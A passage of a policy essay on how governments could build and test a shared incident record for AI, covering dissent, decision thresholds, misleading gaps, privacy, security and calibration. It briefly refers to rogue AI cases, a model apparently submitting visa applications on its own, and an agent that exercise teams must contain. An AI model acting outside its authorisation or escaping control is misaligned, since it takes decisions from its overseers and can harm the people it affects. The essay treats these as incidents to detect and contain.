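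Writing down a dissent doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and inspectors later found no active programme. The bureau's dissent appeared in the secret assessment but not in the public version. Members of Congress could read the secret version before they voted on the war, but reportedly few did.

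The best arrangement is probably one record of facts, one lead assessment and one instruction, with any important dissent beside the assessment instead of in an annex. Suppose several routine letters jump to the top of a hospital's queue, and two teams disagree about whether someone has tampered with Heron 2, the model that sorts them:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Agreed facts | Routine letters at the top of the queue on 1 March; Heron 2, March update |
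| Lead assessment (health team) | 15% chance of tampering, because clerks often move letters by hand |
| Dissent (cyber agency) | 60% chance, because the same trick worked on similar software |
| What would settle it | The booking system's log of manual changes, due at noon |
| Instruction | Nurses at all forty hospitals read every letter until the log arrives |

A compromise figure of about 38% would hide the reason for the disagreement and the fact that checking a log could settle it by noon.

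Officials also need a rule for which dissents to show, or every agency will add one to protect itself. A sensible rule is to show a dissent only if it would change the decision. Suppose a day of extra checks by nurses costs £50,000 and would prevent £200,000 of harm if someone had tampered with the model. The checks are worth paying for if the chance of tampering is above 25% (50,000/200,000). If one agency puts that chance at 15% and another at 60%, the minister needs to hear about the disagreement. If they put it at 40% and 60%, it can stay in the full record, because both estimates justify the checks.

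During an emergency, agencies can't argue for long. The Manchester Arena Inquiry suggests that the emergency services should assess risk jointly, and that if one of them knows the scene best, the others need a good reason to reject its judgement. In an AI incident, the best-informed person may be the developer's on-call engineer or a nurse on the ward, depending on the question.

### How a picture misleads

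Empty areas on a shared picture can look safe. In 2023 a Chinese balloon entered North American airspace undetected because the military had set its early-warning radars to find bombers and missiles. According to Knapp and colleagues, the system filtered out slow objects. A picture of AI could likewise show no incidents at a developer because nobody had looked properly. According to Constantin, OpenAI told British MPs in October 2026 that more cases of rogue AI might come to light.

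People also tend not to notice what is missing. In Manchester, most members of the other emergency services didn't realise that the firefighters weren't there. A fusion team should therefore list the reports it expects and mark the overdue ones. Satellite trackers do something similar when they investigate an object that isn't where they predicted. If a developer usually reports three near misses a month and then reports none for a quarter, someone should call and ask why.

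An exact figure on a map can look like a measurement even when it is a guess. In a Dutch exercise with a gas leak, a fire officer wanted to clear everything within 500 metres, partly because he remembered explosions in Amsterdam. A day later, in a similar exercise, a police officer with expertise in explosives estimated that damage would reach 25 to 50 metres, and the team chose 100 metres. The police in the first exercise didn't have enough people to close off the 500-metre circle, which covers 25 times the area of the 100-metre one.

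Probabilities have the same problem. One nurse's report raised the chance of tampering with Heron 2 from 10% to 36%. But if the 10% was a guess and could have been anywhere from 5% to 20%, the result could be from 21% to 56%. The team should give that range, especially when the decision changes at 25%.

Companies can learn to satisfy an indicator without becoming safer, just as developers can train models to do well on known tests. If officials rank developers by how many safety alerts they resolve within a day, a developer can improve its rank by closing alerts without investigating them. Random checks are a good defence. If a developer wrongly closes 50 alerts a year and auditors re-examine a random 5% of closed alerts, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95^50). Officials could also keep some indicators secret or change them each year.

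Political editing is harder to detect because it may involve only a few words. An adviser might change "likely" to "possible" before a minister announces an AI strategy. The risk is greatest when the person in charge of the picture also promotes the industry or defends the government's policy. Ministers should be able to add a reply to an assessment but not change its text, and an independent auditor should be able to read every earlier version.

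Errors that flatter an organisation can also enter the record without anyone intending to deceive. After the Manchester bombing, the chief constable told an official review that his force could show it had informed the other services about Operation Plato. The force had not informed them, and the inquiry found that he was repeating what others had told him. The force's leaders still hadn't realised the mistake more than nine months after the attack, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. An auditor should therefore check some entries, including undisputed ones, against original call logs and messages.

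A detailed picture also threatens privacy. Chatbot conversations can reveal illnesses, political views and legal problems, and removing names may not protect people. An entry such as "one user in a village of 300 asked how to treat a rare disease" could identify the patient. A fusion team usually needs only counts, such as how many accounts tried a certain attack, and it can leave out groups of fewer than ten people. If there is a serious threat to life, investigators could ask a court for one user's identity. The rules should also bar other agencies from searching the data for unrelated purposes, such as immigration enforcement.

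Finally, the picture itself is worth stealing. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The fusion team could protect its list of vulnerable hospitals by replacing their names with code numbers and leaving the key to the codes with the health ministry. It could also add a few invented hospitals, so that an attack on one of their addresses would reveal a leak.

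An intruder could do more harm by changing an entry than by copying it. If they marked an unrepaired server as "repaired", officials would stop calling the hospital. Two people should approve any change that lowers a danger rating, and the team should regularly confirm a sample of entries by telephone.

### Testing the picture

The simplest test is the delay between an event and its entry. The dates in each entry show how long it took to discover, report and record the event, and each delay has a different remedy. Better monitoring at Anthropic might have shortened the four months the company took to discover its model's first visa application, but a faster fusion team could not have. The average delay will look too short at first because it can't include events nobody has discovered yet, so the team should recalculate old figures each year.

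Another useful measure is the share of serious incidents that the team first learns about from the press. If 20 incidents come to light in a year and the team first learned of eight from the press, the share is 40%. A falling share is encouraging only if the press is still looking for incidents, because the share could fall to zero if newspapers lose interest in AI, even while incidents go unnoticed. The team therefore also needs to search thoroughly for incidents at a few randomly chosen hospitals.

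Forecasts need to be calibrated, which means events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because chance has a large effect on small samples. If a perfectly calibrated team gives ten events a 70% chance, the number that happen will be between five and nine about 92% of the time.

A team can also be well calibrated and useless. Suppose 20 of 100 possible attacks happen. One team gives every attack a 20% chance, which is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide what to defend. Another gives 20 attacks a 60% chance, and 12 of them happen. It gives the other 80 a 10% chance, and eight happen. The Brier score separates the two teams:

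Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. The first team scores 0.16 and the second 0.12. But a good warning can lead to a worse score, because an attack may not happen once hospitals have repaired their servers. Officials should therefore judge the team mainly on forecasts that its warnings don't affect, such as when a developer will release a model.

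None of these measures shows whether the picture improves decisions. Governments need to run exercises with and without it to find out, as in the Air Force test. Teams from hospitals, agencies and developers could respond to an invented incident while organisers record how long the teams take to contain the agent, which hospitals they warn and how many services they shut down unnecessarily.

Such a trial needs more teams than most exercises have. Suppose teams take an average of an hour without the picture and 45 minutes with it, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes in each case. Organisers would need about 30 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If each team instead handled two different incidents, one with the picture and one without, in random order, about 16 teams might be enough. This assumes that teams that are fast in one incident tend to be fast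 in the other (a correlation of 0.5).

The organisers should also plant in the picture a false report of a breach, an empty field where the danger is greatest, and a dissent that turns out to be right. Teams with the picture might contain the agent 15 minutes sooner but believe the false report twice as often. In that case, officials should improve how entries show evidence and doubt before paying for more data.
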